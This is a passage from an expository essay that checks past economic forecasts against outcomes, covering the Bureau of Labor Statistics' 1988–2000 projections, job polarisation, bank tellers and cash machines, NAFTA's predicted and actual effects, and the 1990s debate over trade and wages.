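The Bureau also tended to predict changes that were too small. It expected five occupations to grow by more than 60 per cent, but 39 did. Its careers guide sorted occupations into six categories, from "decline" to "much faster than average". Only 87 of the 338 ended up in the expected category. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections*, 12 either declined when the Bureau had expected very fast growth or grew very fast when it had expected decline.

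#### Which occupations it missed

The Bureau overestimated how many machine operators, assemblers and labourers automation would displace, and projected 2.1 million too few jobs in that group. It underestimated the effect on secretaries, stenographers and typists, and projected over 1 million too many jobs for them. In *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (1997), Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri found that an earlier round of projections had predicted a decline in typists but had also underestimated it.

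The Bureau also projected about 1 million too few computer jobs. Its projection for petrol station attendants was more than twice the number employed in 2000, because most stations had moved to self-service. For 54 per cent of occupations, the main source of error was the staffing pattern, which is the mix of occupations within each industry. The number of jobs in each industry was the main source for 21 per cent, and both mattered about equally for the rest.

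Sewing machine operators were an exception. The Bureau projected that their number would fall by 14 per cent, but it fell by 52 per cent. Its economists had correctly identified cheap imports, production moving to countries with lower wages, and new machinery as the causes. They expected clothing manufacturers to cut jobs by 1.5 per cent a year, but the average was 6 per cent.

#### Comparison with a straight line

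Stekler and Thomas compared the Bureau's projections with a simple method that assumed each industry would grow at the same rate from 1988 to 2000 as it had from 1976 to 1988. They ranked 174 industries by predicted and actual growth, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.64 for both methods. The Bureau identified 12 of the 20 fastest-growing industries, and the simple method identified 13.

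The Bureau did somewhat better on amounts. Its average error across the 174 industries was 19 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the simple method, although the gap almost disappeared when larger industries were given more weight. Its expertise helped more with the nine broad occupational groups, where its average error was 6 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the simple method. For the 338 individual occupations, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was only 0.43. Stekler and Thomas could not calculate the simple method's result for these occupations because definitions had changed.

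Some of the successes were partly luck. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of the 2000 labour force was only 0.2 million too high, out of 141 million people, because two errors nearly cancelled out. The Bureau overestimated the share of people who would seek work, but the Census Bureau population figures it used were too low. With the correct population, its projection would have been 3.8 million too high.

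Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time.

### The shrinking middle

Almost no forecaster predicted job polarisation, in which middle-wage jobs shrink as a share of employment while high-wage and low-wage jobs grow. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), Autor reported that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs, which mostly pay middling wages, together fell from 60 per cent of US employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. The shares of managers, professionals and technicians rose, as did those of lower-paid workers in care, cleaning, food service and security.

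The economists Barry Bluestone and Bennett Harrison came closest to predicting what happened. In the 1980s they warned that the United States was losing working-class jobs with middle-class pay and replacing them with low-wage service work. According to a summary by the research project Technequality, they blamed factory closures, outsourcing, trade, weaker unions and a falling real minimum wage. They were right about the direction of change, and probably about some of the causes, but they did not foresee how much clerical work computers would take over.

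Most forecasters grouped jobs by industry or by education, and polarisation is hard to see in either grouping. In the 1990s, economists argued over whether technology or trade was the main cause of rising wage inequality. The leading theory was that computers helped educated workers at the expense of everyone else. Because it divided workers into only two kinds, it could not explain why employers wanted more cleaners and care workers but fewer bookkeepers.

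#### The task model

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane offered a better explanation in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They treated a job as a collection of tasks, and called a task routine if a programmer could write down every step as an explicit rule. Bookkeeping is routine mental work, and repetitive assembly is routine manual work. Managing people and doing research are not routine, because much of the work calls for judgement. Cleaning a cluttered room is not routine either, because it was very hard to describe in rules, though it is easy for a person. Many routine tasks belonged to jobs in the middle of the pay scale.

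Their simplest model has the equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing power measured in the same units, N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Adding R and C means that a computer can replace a routine worker completely. Non-routine labour is separate because computers can make it more productive but cannot replace it.

If β is one half, and falling prices lead employers to buy enough computing power to quadruple total routine input while non-routine labour stays the same, output doubles. An extra hour of non-routine work doubles in value, while an extra hour of routine work loses half its value. This gives workers a reason to move into non-routine jobs, although the model does not show how long the move takes or what it costs them.

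Autor, Levy and Murnane tested the model by combining US government ratings of what each occupation required with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster also moved faster from routine to non-routine tasks. This shift also occurred among workers with the same level of education. The researchers estimated that changes in tasks could explain 60 per cent of the growth in demand for college graduates, relative to other workers, between 1970 and 1998.

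Nearly half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which a forecaster who counted only job titles would have missed. Lumen Learning's *Computer Technology Increases the Demand for Some Workers* compares two editions of the government's careers guide. The 1976 edition described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties, mostly by typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000, the guide said the role had "greatly evolved" because of office automation.

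The evidence is limited because industries that were already reorganising their work may have bought the most computers, and the government's ratings only roughly measured what people did at work. Autor, Levy and Murnane were also explaining changes that had already happened, so their success does not count as a forecast. Their model still helped other economists understand polarisation. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning soon found that, since the 1970s, British employment had also grown most in the best-paid and worst-paid jobs.

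### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers show how a machine can take over much of a job without reducing the number of people who do it, at least for a time. Counting out cash and recording deposits are routine tasks. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970 and had about 400,000 by 2010. Yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010.

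The economist James Bessen found that the average urban bank branch employed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Having fewer tellers made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 per cent more of them in cities. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling services and dealing with customers' problems.

Twenty tellers in each of 100 branches make 2,000 jobs, while 13 in each of 143 branches make 1,859. On these averages, the new branches replaced most of the lost jobs but not all of them, although people often use this case to argue that automation creates as many jobs as it destroys. Some of the new branches would probably have opened anyway, because state governments and Congress relaxed the laws that had restricted where banks could operate.

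The Bureau projected 546,000 teller jobs in 2000, and there were 555,000. The error was only 1.6 per cent because two larger mistakes almost cancelled out, one about the number of jobs in each industry and the other about staffing patterns. Alpert and Auyer recalculated each projection to separate these sources of error. If the Bureau had known the correct number of jobs in each industry, its teller figure would have been off by 18 per cent. If it had known the correct staffing patterns instead, the figure would have been off by 15 per cent.

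Teller numbers peaked at about 600,000 shortly before 2010, then fell to about 350,000 by 2023. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but online and mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit them, and banks closed thousands. Leontief and Duchin had projected a fall to 404,000 tellers by 1995. They were right about the direction but expected the fall decades too early, and much of it came from a technology they had not modelled.

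## NAFTA: what was predicted and what happened

Many economists estimated NAFTA's effect on employment before the US Congress approved it in November 1993, whereas few had done so for office computers. *Estimating the Effects of NAFTA* (Arnold 1993) reviewed 19 studies for the Congressional Budget Office. Arnold chose them before NAFTA took effect, so hindsight could not bias the selection. Most of the studies concentrated on Mexico because the United States and Canada were already removing tariffs on each other's goods under an earlier agreement.

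### The competing forecasts

The most widely quoted forecast came from Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, economists at the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank that favoured freer trade. Hufbauer wrote in *North American Free Trade Agreement* that NAFTA would create about 171,000 net new American jobs by 1995, compared with 1990. He and Schott also expected the United States to run a trade surplus with Mexico for many years. In their 1993 book, quoted in Citizens Trade Campaign's *Pro-Nafta Forecasts Have Failed Spectacularly* (2011), they put the surplus at $7–9 billion a year by 1995 and $9–12 billion between 2000 and 2010.

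Officials rounded the number of jobs up to 200,000. Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen told business leaders the jobs would appear within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

In September 1993 the Clinton administration released a letter in which 283 economists, including 12 Nobel laureates, urged Congress to ratify NAFTA. They wrote that warnings of "an exodus of U.S. jobs to Mexico are without basis", arguing in part that tariffs would fall too gradually to cause job losses. The White House's *NAFTA Notes* (1993) said more than 300 economists endorsed the agreement as a "net job-gainer". Deseret News' *Leading U.S. Economists Agree NAFTA Is Beneficial* (1993) reported "startling unanimity" in a profession known for disagreement.

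Ross Perot, who won 19 per cent of the vote as an independent in the 1992 presidential election, predicted the opposite. In a televised debate he argued that a manufacturer paying $12 to $14 an hour could move to Mexico and pay $1. He did not say in that debate how many jobs would be lost or when, but by a "giant sucking sound" he clearly meant a very large loss.

Arnold answered that Mexican wages were low because productivity was low, so the average Mexican firm had no cost advantage. Faux, writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with trade-union funding, replied in *The Failed Case for NAFTA* (June 1993) that productivity in Mexico's export industries was 80 to 100 per cent of the American level, while wages were 10 to 15 per cent. Both could be right, because Arnold was describing Mexican firms in general and Faux only the factories that sold to Americans. The average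 matters more for forecasting the national total of jobs, but the export factories mattered more to an American town that made the same products.

Faux cited an estimate that NAFTA would eliminate half a million American jobs. Clyde Prestowitz and colleagues at the Economic Strategy Institute predicted a loss of 400,000 to 900,000 jobs and a trade deficit with Mexico of $13.5 billion to $30 billion by 1999. Arnold thought their forecast was "most likely" wrong. Prestowitz nevertheless came to support the agreement, and the White House quoted him as saying that it would leave America better off "even with its imperfections".

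Academic economists who used general equilibrium models mostly expected NAFTA to have small effects on the United States. *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe and Kehoe, 1995) summarised four teams' results. The estimated gain in economic welfare, roughly what people can afford to consume, was worth 2 to 5 per cent of GDP in Mexico, about 0.1 per cent in the United States and nothing in Canada.

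Arnold calculated from three studies that 29,800, 32,400 or 55,300 American jobs would move from shrinking industries to growing ones over many years. By comparison, American employers dismissed between 1.5 and 2.7 million workers each year from 1981 to 1990. Arnold expected the harm to workers in shrinking industries to be temporary and did not examine effects on individual states or regions.

### How a trade surplus became a jobs forecast

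Hufbauer and Schott began by estimating how NAFTA and Mexico's own economic reforms would change trade by 1995. They looked at how exports had grown in 31 other cases in which developing countries had opened their markets, and assumed a large inflow of foreign investment into Mexico. In an early version, which Arnold reviewed, American exports to Mexico rose by $16.7 billion and imports from Mexico by $7.7 billion. This improved the US trade balance by $9 billion. They then assumed that each $1 billion supported 14,500 American jobs:

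9 × 14,500 = 130,500

Hufbauer and Schott rounded their estimate to 130,000 jobs, then raised it to about 170,000 in their 1993 book. Most of these jobs did not depend on how Congress voted. Faux pointed out that Mexico had already carried out the reforms, and that by Hufbauer and Schott's own figures only 23,000 jobs were left for NAFTA to create.

Prestowitz and colleagues used the same method but reached the opposite conclusion because they expected a trade deficit instead of a surplus. They assumed that each $1 billion of deficit would eliminate 30,000 jobs.

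Arnold rejected both calculations. The number of jobs needed to produce $1 billion of traded goods depends on the product. Making clothes, for example, takes more workers than making the same value of cloth. A country with a larger trade deficit must also be investing more or saving less, and the extra investment or consumption employs people too. Arnold argued that in the long run, wages adjust until most people who want work can find it. In the late 1980s, the United States had both large trade deficits and full employment, which would be hard to explain if every $1 billion of deficit removed a fixed number of jobs.

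### The peso crisis

The forecast surplus disappeared within a year of NAFTA's start. Mexico had been paying for many of its imports with short-term foreign money attracted by high interest rates, and its government was keeping the peso's value high. In December 1994, as its foreign currency reserves ran down, the government let the peso fall. *False Prophets* (Lee 1995), also written for the Economic Policy Institute, reports that the peso had lost almost half its value by the middle of 1995. American goods became much more expensive in Mexico just as a severe recession left Mexicans with less to spend.

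The United States had a trade surplus with Mexico of $1.7 billion in 1993 and a deficit of about $16 billion in 1996. Multiplying the trade balance by a fixed number of jobs, as NAFTA's supporters had done, now gave a job loss instead of a gain. Lee used their formula in 1995 and got a loss of about 300,000 jobs.

The two sides went on using the formula for years. In 1997 President Clinton reported to Congress that trade with Mexico and Canada supported 311,000 more jobs than before NAFTA. This method counts the jobs that exports support, as the Economic Policy Institute explained. *The Failed Experiment*, a critical assessment published the same year, subtracted imports and estimated a loss of 420,208 jobs. Neither number measures NAFTA's effect. About 137 million Americans had jobs by 2000, so a gain or loss of a few hundred thousand would be hard to see in the national total. In *NAFTA's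 Bad Rap*, Hufbauer and Schott (2008) gave "no net effect" on employment as their best guess, and Arnold had expected the same in the long run.

Faux correctly predicted that the peso would fall, probably after Mexico's 1994 election, and that the American surplus would fall with it. Hufbauer also expected the peso to lose 10 to 20 per cent. Faux noted that a 10 per cent fall would cancel the price advantage American exporters gained from the removal of Mexico's tariffs, which averaged about 10 per cent. Hufbauer and Schott's forecast of a lasting surplus was therefore doubtful even if the peso fell only as much as Hufbauer expected.

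The crisis explains why the balance changed so suddenly, but not why the deficit lasted. In 1999, when Mexico had recovered, the deficit was about $23 billion, near the middle of Prestowitz's range. In 2007 it was $47 billion even excluding oil and other energy. From 1998, Mexico had a trade deficit with the world and a surplus with the United States, its largest customer. Arnold had thought such a surplus very unlikely because he expected foreign investment to push Mexico's trade with the world into deficit. The dissenters were right about the trade balance, but this does not make their forecasts of job losses right, because the formula they used was wrong in either direction.

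### How the trade models worked

The general equilibrium models did not use this formula. Economists build them from tables of what each industry buys from every other, as in Leontief and Duchin's model of automation. They then add households that earn and spend income, and let prices and wages change (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, *Quantitative Trade Models*, 2016).

The economist first calibrates the model to a single year, such as 1989, by choosing its numbers so that the solution reproduces that year's production, spending and trade. Because the economist chose the numbers to produce this match, it is no evidence that the model can predict another year.

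The next step deals with the fact that countries buy and sell the same kinds of goods. The United States both imports and exports cars, which makes no sense in a simple model where all cars are identical and everyone buys the cheapest. Most modellers followed the economist Paul Armington, who in 1969 proposed treating each country's version of a good as a different product. A Mexican buyer then divides spending between Mexican and American chairs according to their prices:

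M / D = k × (P_D / P_M)^σ

Here M and D are the quantities of imported and domestic chairs, P_M and P_D are their prices, and k is a number that makes the equation fit the starting year. The exponent σ is the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between countries' versions when relative prices change. The economist has to take it from other evidence, because one year's data can't show how buyers respond to a price change.

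Suppose Mexicans buy 10 American chairs for every 100 Mexican ones and pay a 10 per cent tariff on the American chairs. If the tariff is removed and other prices stay the same, the ratio of American to Mexican chairs rises by a factor of 1.1^σ, where σ is the elasticity. Mexicans then buy about 13 American chairs for every 100 Mexican ones if the elasticity is 3, and about 21 if it is 8. If they bought no American chairs in the starting year, the model predicts that they will still buy none, however much the tariff falls.

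To simulate NAFTA, economists set the tariffs in a model to zero and solved it again. The forecast was the difference between the old and new solutions. Most of these forecasts had no dates and left out what would happen to workers during the transition.

Most of the models also assumed full employment in the United States, with wages adjusting until employers wanted to hire every worker, so they could not predict a national job loss or gain. Arnold considered this assumption reasonable for the long run. A team led by David Roland-Holst fixed wages and let employment vary. One version of their model predicted a 2.47 per cent rise in US employment, or nearly 3 million jobs, though this included the effect of removing barriers between the United States and Canada. Many modellers also fixed the trade balance, so their models could not predict the large swing in it that followed the peso crisis.

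Assumptions about competition could matter just as much. Horacio Sobarzo modelled the Mexican economy and found that free trade would raise GDP by 1.1 per cent under one assumption about how firms set prices and by 15.5 per cent under another.

### Predicted and actual trade

Timothy Kehoe, who had worked on Sobarzo's model, later checked the forecasts against what happened. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003), he found that three of the most prominent models had "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade and failed to predict much of how that effect varied across industries.

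The table below gives some of his later figures for Sobarzo's model. They show the percentage change in Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada, relative to Mexican GDP, between 1989 and 2009. The last column comes from a simple rule that Kehoe and colleagues devised afterwards.

| Industry | Sobarzo's model | Actual | Kehoe's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal products | +9.5 | +94.8 | +90.9 |
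| Non-electrical machinery | +20.7 | +115.8 | +76.9 |
| Chemicals | −2.7 | +218.5 | +115.9 |
| Textiles | −1.2 | +131.3 | +175.7 |
| Tobacco | −11.6 | +575.5 | +340.5 |
| Wood | +11.7 | +2.9 | +65.6 |

Metal products are a fair example because their growth was the median among the 21 industries. Sobarzo's model predicted that imports would fall in nine industries, but they rose in eight of those. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was −0.12, so the model did not help identify the industries where trade would grow most.

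Comparing the amounts is somewhat unfair to Sobarzo, who simulated only the removal of trade barriers, while the actual figures also include everything else that affected trade over 20 years. But a forecaster who understood which industries the agreement would affect should still have got a positive correlation, unless other events overwhelmed NAFTA's effect.

#### Goods that countries had hardly traded

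Kehoe attributes the models' errors to the way they identified what a country was good at selling. They predicted that exports would grow most in goods the country already exported in large amounts before the tariff cut, and that goods it hardly exported would stay unimportant. The reverse often happened. Kehoe and Kim Ruhl found that after trade agreements, trade grew disproportionately in goods that countries had previously exchanged little or not at all.

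They identify these goods by ranking a country's exports to a partner from smallest to largest and taking the products that make up the bottom 10 per cent of trade. Of 1,855 products that Canada sold to Mexico, 1,326 fell into this group, while the six largest accounted for another 10 per cent of trade. Kehoe's rule predicts faster growth in industries where these little-traded products made up a larger share of trade beforehand. Within metal products, for example, trade in scissors and blades rose by 175 per cent and trade in a miscellaneous category of nickel articles rose by more than 1,800 per cent, while trade in wrenches and spanners fell by 6 per cent.

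The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual changes in the table. This is a clear improvement, but Kehoe knew the outcome when he tested it, and he calls the rule "atheoretical" because it does not explain why the little-traded goods grow. It also worked worst for Mexican exports to the United States, where the correlation was only 0.19. This was the trade that mattered most to American workers who competed with Mexico. (Kehoe and colleagues have since applied the rule to later agreements.)

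Little-traded goods accounted for only about 10 per cent of the growth in trade among the NAFTA countries. They may help explain which industries grew, but something else must explain most of the models' underestimate of total trade growth.

The choice of elasticities probably explains part of the earlier models' error. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, simulated NAFTA again using two newer models and data from around 1990. One model, which uses the Armington approach, badly underestimated the growth in trade when they set every elasticity to 3. With elasticities of 8, its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the actual changes across industries and pairs of countries, excluding the small trade between Canada and Mexico. The other model, in which firms differ in productivity, reached 0.95. A general equilibrium model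 could therefore have predicted NAFTA's trade effects well, but it is less clear whether economists would have chosen the right one in 1992, before they could compare its predictions with actual trade.

### A small national gain

The early models look more accurate on each country's overall gain or loss. Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro later estimated that NAFTA raised welfare by 0.08 per cent in the United States and 1.31 per cent in Mexico, and reduced it by 0.06 per cent in Canada. The American and Canadian results are close to the earlier consensus of 0.1 per cent and zero, while Mexico's is below the forecast of 2 to 5 per cent. John Romalis estimated a net American benefit of about zero. Hufbauer and Schott's "rough calculation" in 2008 was much higher, at $60 billion a year, or about 0.4 per cent of national income.

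These checks are only partly independent of the forecast. Nobody can observe welfare directly, and Caliendo and Parro also used a general equilibrium model, though one with better data and a fuller account of supply chains. Their result supports the forecast, but any error that comes from using this type of model would affect both.

Models so wrong about trade could be about right on welfare because American tariffs were already low, averaging 4.7 per cent on manufactured goods. A 5 per cent tariff keeps out only imports that would save the buyer less than about 5 per cent. If removing it brings in another $100 billion of imports, buyers save at most $5 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of a $7 trillion economy. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about imports by tens of billions of dollars and hardly change the estimate of the national gain. But those imports compete with particular factories,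 so an error of that size matters a great deal to the people who work in them.

### Where American workers lost

In *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (2010), McLaren and Hakobyan searched US census data from 1990 and 2000 for these workers. They divided the country into 543 areas and calculated how much tariff protection each area's industries had against Mexican imports in 1990. They gave more weight to industries that employed many local workers. They also gave more weight to industries in which Mexico was a strong exporter, because a tariff on goods Mexico could not sell gave workers no protection.

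Workers who had not finished high school did worst. In the most vulnerable areas, their wages grew up to 8 percentage points less over the decade than those of similar workers in areas with no protection to lose. Wages in the most protected industries grew up to 16 points less than in unprotected industries. Even a waitress in a South Carolina town that depended on clothing and shoe factories would earn less than she otherwise might have, because former factory workers would compete for jobs like hers. The effects on college graduates were small and statistically insignificant, and McLaren and Hakobyan thought the effect on the average worker was probably close to zero.

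This fits the models' national forecast, but Arnold had also expected real wages to rise even for unskilled workers. That may have happened on average, even though some clothing workers' pay fell well behind.

#### Employment in exposed counties

Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2021), in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, used a similar measure of exposure to study annual employment in 2,924 counties. They found that the most exposed counties were not already declining before NAFTA, but that employment there began to fall behind in 1994.

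By 2000, employment in the most exposed quarter of counties had dropped by 5 to 8 log points relative to the least exposed quarter. A log point is about 1 per cent for changes of this size. In a county with about 14,600 jobs, the estimates imply a shortfall of roughly 550 to 1,050 jobs.

Exposed counties differed from others in ways that could have led to job losses even without NAFTA. Many were in the South, and they had lower incomes, fewer graduates and more manufacturing. The results barely changed when Choi and colleagues allowed for separate trends in counties with more manufacturing and in counties that later faced more competition from China. Allowing for the share of graduates reduced the estimate more, to around 4 log points. They also considered whether the fall in the peso caused the job losses. The weaker peso made all Mexican goods cheaper, including those that had never faced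 a tariff, but job losses were larger where tariffs had given local industries more protection.

Like McLaren and Hakobyan, Choi and colleagues estimate relative effects and make no claim about the total effect on the country. If NAFTA cut employment by 3 per cent in exposed counties and raised it by 3 per cent in the others, the relative loss would be about 6 per cent, even if the country as a whole had lost no jobs. Multiplying the county estimate by the US population would therefore not give the national job loss, and the estimate does not contradict Hufbauer and Schott's later view that NAFTA had no net effect on employment.

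#### Which forecasters foresaw this

The forecasts of which industries would lose were reasonable. Arnold expected the most harm in industries that used many unskilled workers and were protected by high American trade barriers, as clothing was. One study in the review predicted a 5 per cent fall in clothing output. But the studies' national totals could not show how many jobs a particular county might lose.

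Faux came closer to what happened. He warned that clothing and textile firms employed 1.7 million people, mostly in inner cities and poor rural areas with few other jobs, and that workers who lost jobs to imports usually ended up in worse ones. The evidence does not support his forecast of a large national job loss, but he was right about where the harm would fall, and his reasoning was sound.

Companies and workers had far less time to adjust to NAFTA than the 283 economists' letter implied. Half of all tariffs on Mexican goods went to zero in the agreement's first year, and most of the remaining cuts came within two years. By mid-1995 the US government had certified almost 35,000 workers for a special NAFTA assistance programme, according to Lee. That already exceeded two of the three totals Arnold had calculated for "many years". The comparison is imperfect because workers who lost their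 jobs to imports from Mexico or Canada could qualify even if a tariff cut was not the cause.

People did not leave the exposed counties in large numbers. Choi and colleagues found no effect on population, and could rule out a relative fall of more than about 1.5 per cent by 2000. Earlier studies of the China shock had also found little or no movement. Petitions for trade adjustment assistance, which offers displaced workers income support and retraining, covered only about 5 per cent of the estimated job losses, and extra disability awards were equivalent to less than 10 per cent of them.

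Choi and colleagues found that allowing for new export opportunities in Mexico and cheaper supplies made little difference to their estimates for these places, because NAFTA tended to help and hurt the same industries. In *Local-Labor-Market Effects of NAFTA*, Hakobyan and McLaren (2018) expected to find higher wage growth where Mexico had cut its tariffs on American goods, but found lower wage growth among workers without degrees. Their tentative explanation is that the cuts made it cheaper for American companies to send parts to Mexico for assembly. If this is right, even a forecaster who correctly predicted the growth in exports could have been wrong about its effect on workers.

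### What happened in Mexico

Economists expected NAFTA to affect Mexico much more than the United States, because Mexico's economy was only about 4 per cent as large and its trade barriers were higher. Hufbauer and Schott estimated early on that NAFTA and Mexico's other reforms would create 609,000 Mexican jobs by 1995 and raise wages by 8.7 per cent. In 1995, the Mexican embassy expected Mexico to lose 800,000 jobs.

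NAFTA does not deserve all the blame for this. Lee accepted that NAFTA alone had not caused the peso crisis, but argued that enthusiasm for the agreement had attracted speculative money that investors later withdrew. The Clinton administration thought that NAFTA had, if anything, supported investors' confidence and limited the peso's fall.

Mexico's longer-run growth was also disappointing. Hufbauer and Schott had assumed that Mexican income per person would grow by 4 per cent a year, twice the American rate. Between 1995 and 2007 Mexico's whole economy grew by 3.7 per cent a year and the American economy by 3.1 per cent. The gap in growth per person was even smaller because Mexico's population grew faster. Starting in 1995 also makes Mexico's growth look stronger, because its economy was then in deep recession. In 2008 Hufbauer and Schott acknowledged that Mexico's gains were "well below"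 what politicians had promised, and blamed weak tax and energy policy, corruption and drug violence.

#### Migration

Politicians had also promised that NAFTA would reduce migration to the United States by narrowing the wage gap. Economists' forecasts were more cautious and depended heavily on their assumptions. One model that Arnold reviewed predicted 610,000 extra migrants over the years if Mexico removed all its trade barriers and farm subsidies and its economy grew no faster. With slower farm reform and a 10 per cent increase in Mexico's stock of buildings and equipment, the same model predicted 2,000 fewer. Faux expected more migration because American grain would drive poor farmers off the land.

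The number of Mexicans living illegally in the United States rose from 2.5 million in 1995 to 6.6 million in 2006. Faux was right about the direction, but the peso crisis and Mexico's age structure could account for much of the increase. Philip Martin, who studied migration, had forecast that numbers would rise in the 1990s and 2000s and decline after two or three decades, because Mexico's working-age population would grow quickly until about 2015 and then more slowly. The number living illegally in the United States began to fall after 2007, somewhat earlier than Martin expected and during an American recession.

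#### Regions and farms

Mexico's gains and losses also varied by region. Gordon Hanson found that manufacturing employment shrank in Mexico City and grew in the north, close to American customers. He found that poverty and inequality in the regions most open to the world economy fell relative to the rest of the country.

Arnold expected Mexican maize growing to decline substantially, and Faux expected large numbers of farm families to lose their livelihoods. But Silvia Prina found that small farmers tended to benefit from NAFTA on balance, and that it had little effect on rural workers without land.

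## What economists expected from trade with China before 2001

The NAFTA forecasts were part of a wider argument about imports from low-wage countries. Between 1979 and 1990 the weekly earnings of American workers with some college education grew 17 per cent more than those of workers with a high school education or less. Poorer countries were selling the United States more manufactured goods in the same years, and economists spent much of the 1990s studying whether these imports had widened the pay gap. Most concluded that imports were a minor cause, and they still held that view when China was negotiating to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade. China joined in December 2001.

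### Counting the workers in imports

In 1941 Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson showed how trade could reduce some people's wages in a country that was getting richer overall. Suppose a rich country makes aircraft, mostly with skilled workers, and shirts, mostly with unskilled ones. Cheap imports push down the price of shirts, and shirt factories close. Aircraft makers expand, but they need fewer unskilled workers for each dollar of output than shirt factories did. Unskilled wages therefore fall until employers are willing to hire the remaining unskilled workers.

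The American trade economist Paul Krugman (2008), in *Trade and Wages, Reconsidered*, gives the link between prices and wages in this theory:

change in relative price = (a − b) × change in relative wage

Here a and b are skilled workers' shares of the cost of making aircraft and shirts. If the shares are two thirds and one third, a 3 per cent rise in skilled wages relative to unskilled wages goes with only a 1 per cent rise in the price of aircraft relative to shirts. Such a small change is hard to find in price statistics, so many economists counted workers instead.

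Their approach, the factor-content method, treats imports as if they were extra workers. The economist estimates how many skilled and unskilled workers it would have taken to make the imported goods at home, then subtracts the number who make exports. The effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with another when relative pay changes.

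Lawrence and Evans (1996), in *Trade and Wages*, used the method to examine a hypothetical future in which American imports of manufactured goods from developing countries grew fivefold in fifteen years, from $140 billion to about $690 billion. In their scenario, these imports eliminated every manufacturing industry that relied mainly on less-educated workers, while exporters of machinery, chemicals and other high-skill goods expanded by the same value.

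| Workers | Jobs lost | Jobs gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 6.4 million | 3.8 million | −2.6 million |
| Some college | 2.3 million | 3.8 million | +1.5 million |

Across the whole economy, this reduced the demand for high school workers relative to college workers by 7.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, their relative wages would also fall by 7.5 per cent. Lawrence and Evans lowered this estimate to 3.5 per cent because productivity and the labour force would grow over fifteen years, so the same imports would replace a smaller share of workers. An elasticity of 0.5 roughly doubled the fall in relative wages.

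Lawrence and Evans found that even the loss of almost half of all American manufacturing jobs would have a small effect on wages. They assumed that exports would rise as much as imports and that every displaced worker would find another job, but they did not consider where the new jobs would be.

### Why most economists blamed technology

Studies of past trade also found modest effects. In *Growing World Trade*, Krugman (1995) estimated that imports from newly industrialising countries, worth about 2 per cent of rich countries' output, had raised skilled wages by 3 per cent relative to unskilled wages. That was about a tenth of the increase in American wage inequality since the early 1970s. Three other well-known estimates from 1996 and 1997 ranged from 1.4 to 7 percentage points. None of the four estimates used data from after 1995.

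Most economists thought that new technology, especially computers, had done more than trade to raise the demand for educated workers. Lawrence Katz gave one of the main reasons in his comment on Krugman's 2008 paper. If trade had made graduates more expensive, each industry should have employed relatively fewer of them. Instead, almost every American industry employed relatively more, including services that faced little foreign competition.

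In 1995, Krugman rejected "apocalyptic predictions" about trade's future effects and did not expect trade to become much more harmful. He reasoned that rich countries would eventually stop making the goods that poor countries exported. After that, cheaper imports would no longer reduce unskilled wages, because no local workers would be competing with them. In his model, with a realistic share of spending on services, skilled wages could rise by at most 17 per cent relative to unskilled wages.

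### Wood and Rodrik

Adrian Wood, a British economist who had worked at the World Bank, thought the usual calculations missed most of trade's effect on jobs in rich countries because those countries had already stopped making the cheapest goods. The remaining shoe factories, for example, might make expensive shoes with few workers. A calculation based on those factories would show that imported shoes replaced few jobs, even though making the cheap shoes at home would have taken many more people. In *The factor content of north-south trade in manufactures reconsidered*, Wood (1991) estimated that allowing for this made the effect about ten times as large.

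In *North-South Trade, Employment and Inequality*, Wood (1994) argued that trade with developing countries was the main cause of rising inequality in the United States and of chronic unemployment in Europe. He estimated that this trade had cut the demand for unskilled workers relative to skilled ones by about 25 per cent by 1990, according to SUNS (1994), a news service on trade and development. The estimate included allowances for services and for labour-saving technology that firms had adopted because of foreign competition. Wood admitted that the method was partly guesswork. Richard Cooper, commenting on Krugman's 1995 paper, complained that Wood had arbitrarily multiplied an initial figure by four to make these allowances.

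Wood was right that imports could destroy a large number of factory jobs, but the evidence that they were the main cause of inequality is much weaker. In a later paper, *The 1990s trade and wages debate in retrospect*, Wood (2018) estimated that by 2011 trade with developing countries had reduced manufacturing employment in richer countries by about 12 million jobs. Actual manufacturing employment in those countries fell by 18 million between 1985 and 2014. But he found that trade explained less than half of the increase in relative demand for graduates, and most of that increase had happened before 2000, when China's exports took off. His calculation doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out some of the ways trade could affect wages, including by encouraging firms to automate. He also acknowledged that economists on both sides of the debate had forgotten how badly trade could hurt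 particular places, because their theory assumed that workers could move freely.

In *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997), Dani Rodrik argued that even if imports hardly change the demand for unskilled workers, employers who can move production abroad can replace those workers more easily, which weakens their bargaining position and makes their pay less secure. He also argued that governments find it harder to tax companies that can move abroad, just as workers need more protection, and he warned of a political backlash. He gave no job estimates or dates. The backlash came, although economists still disagree about how much trade contributed to it.

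### The 1999 study of China's tariffs

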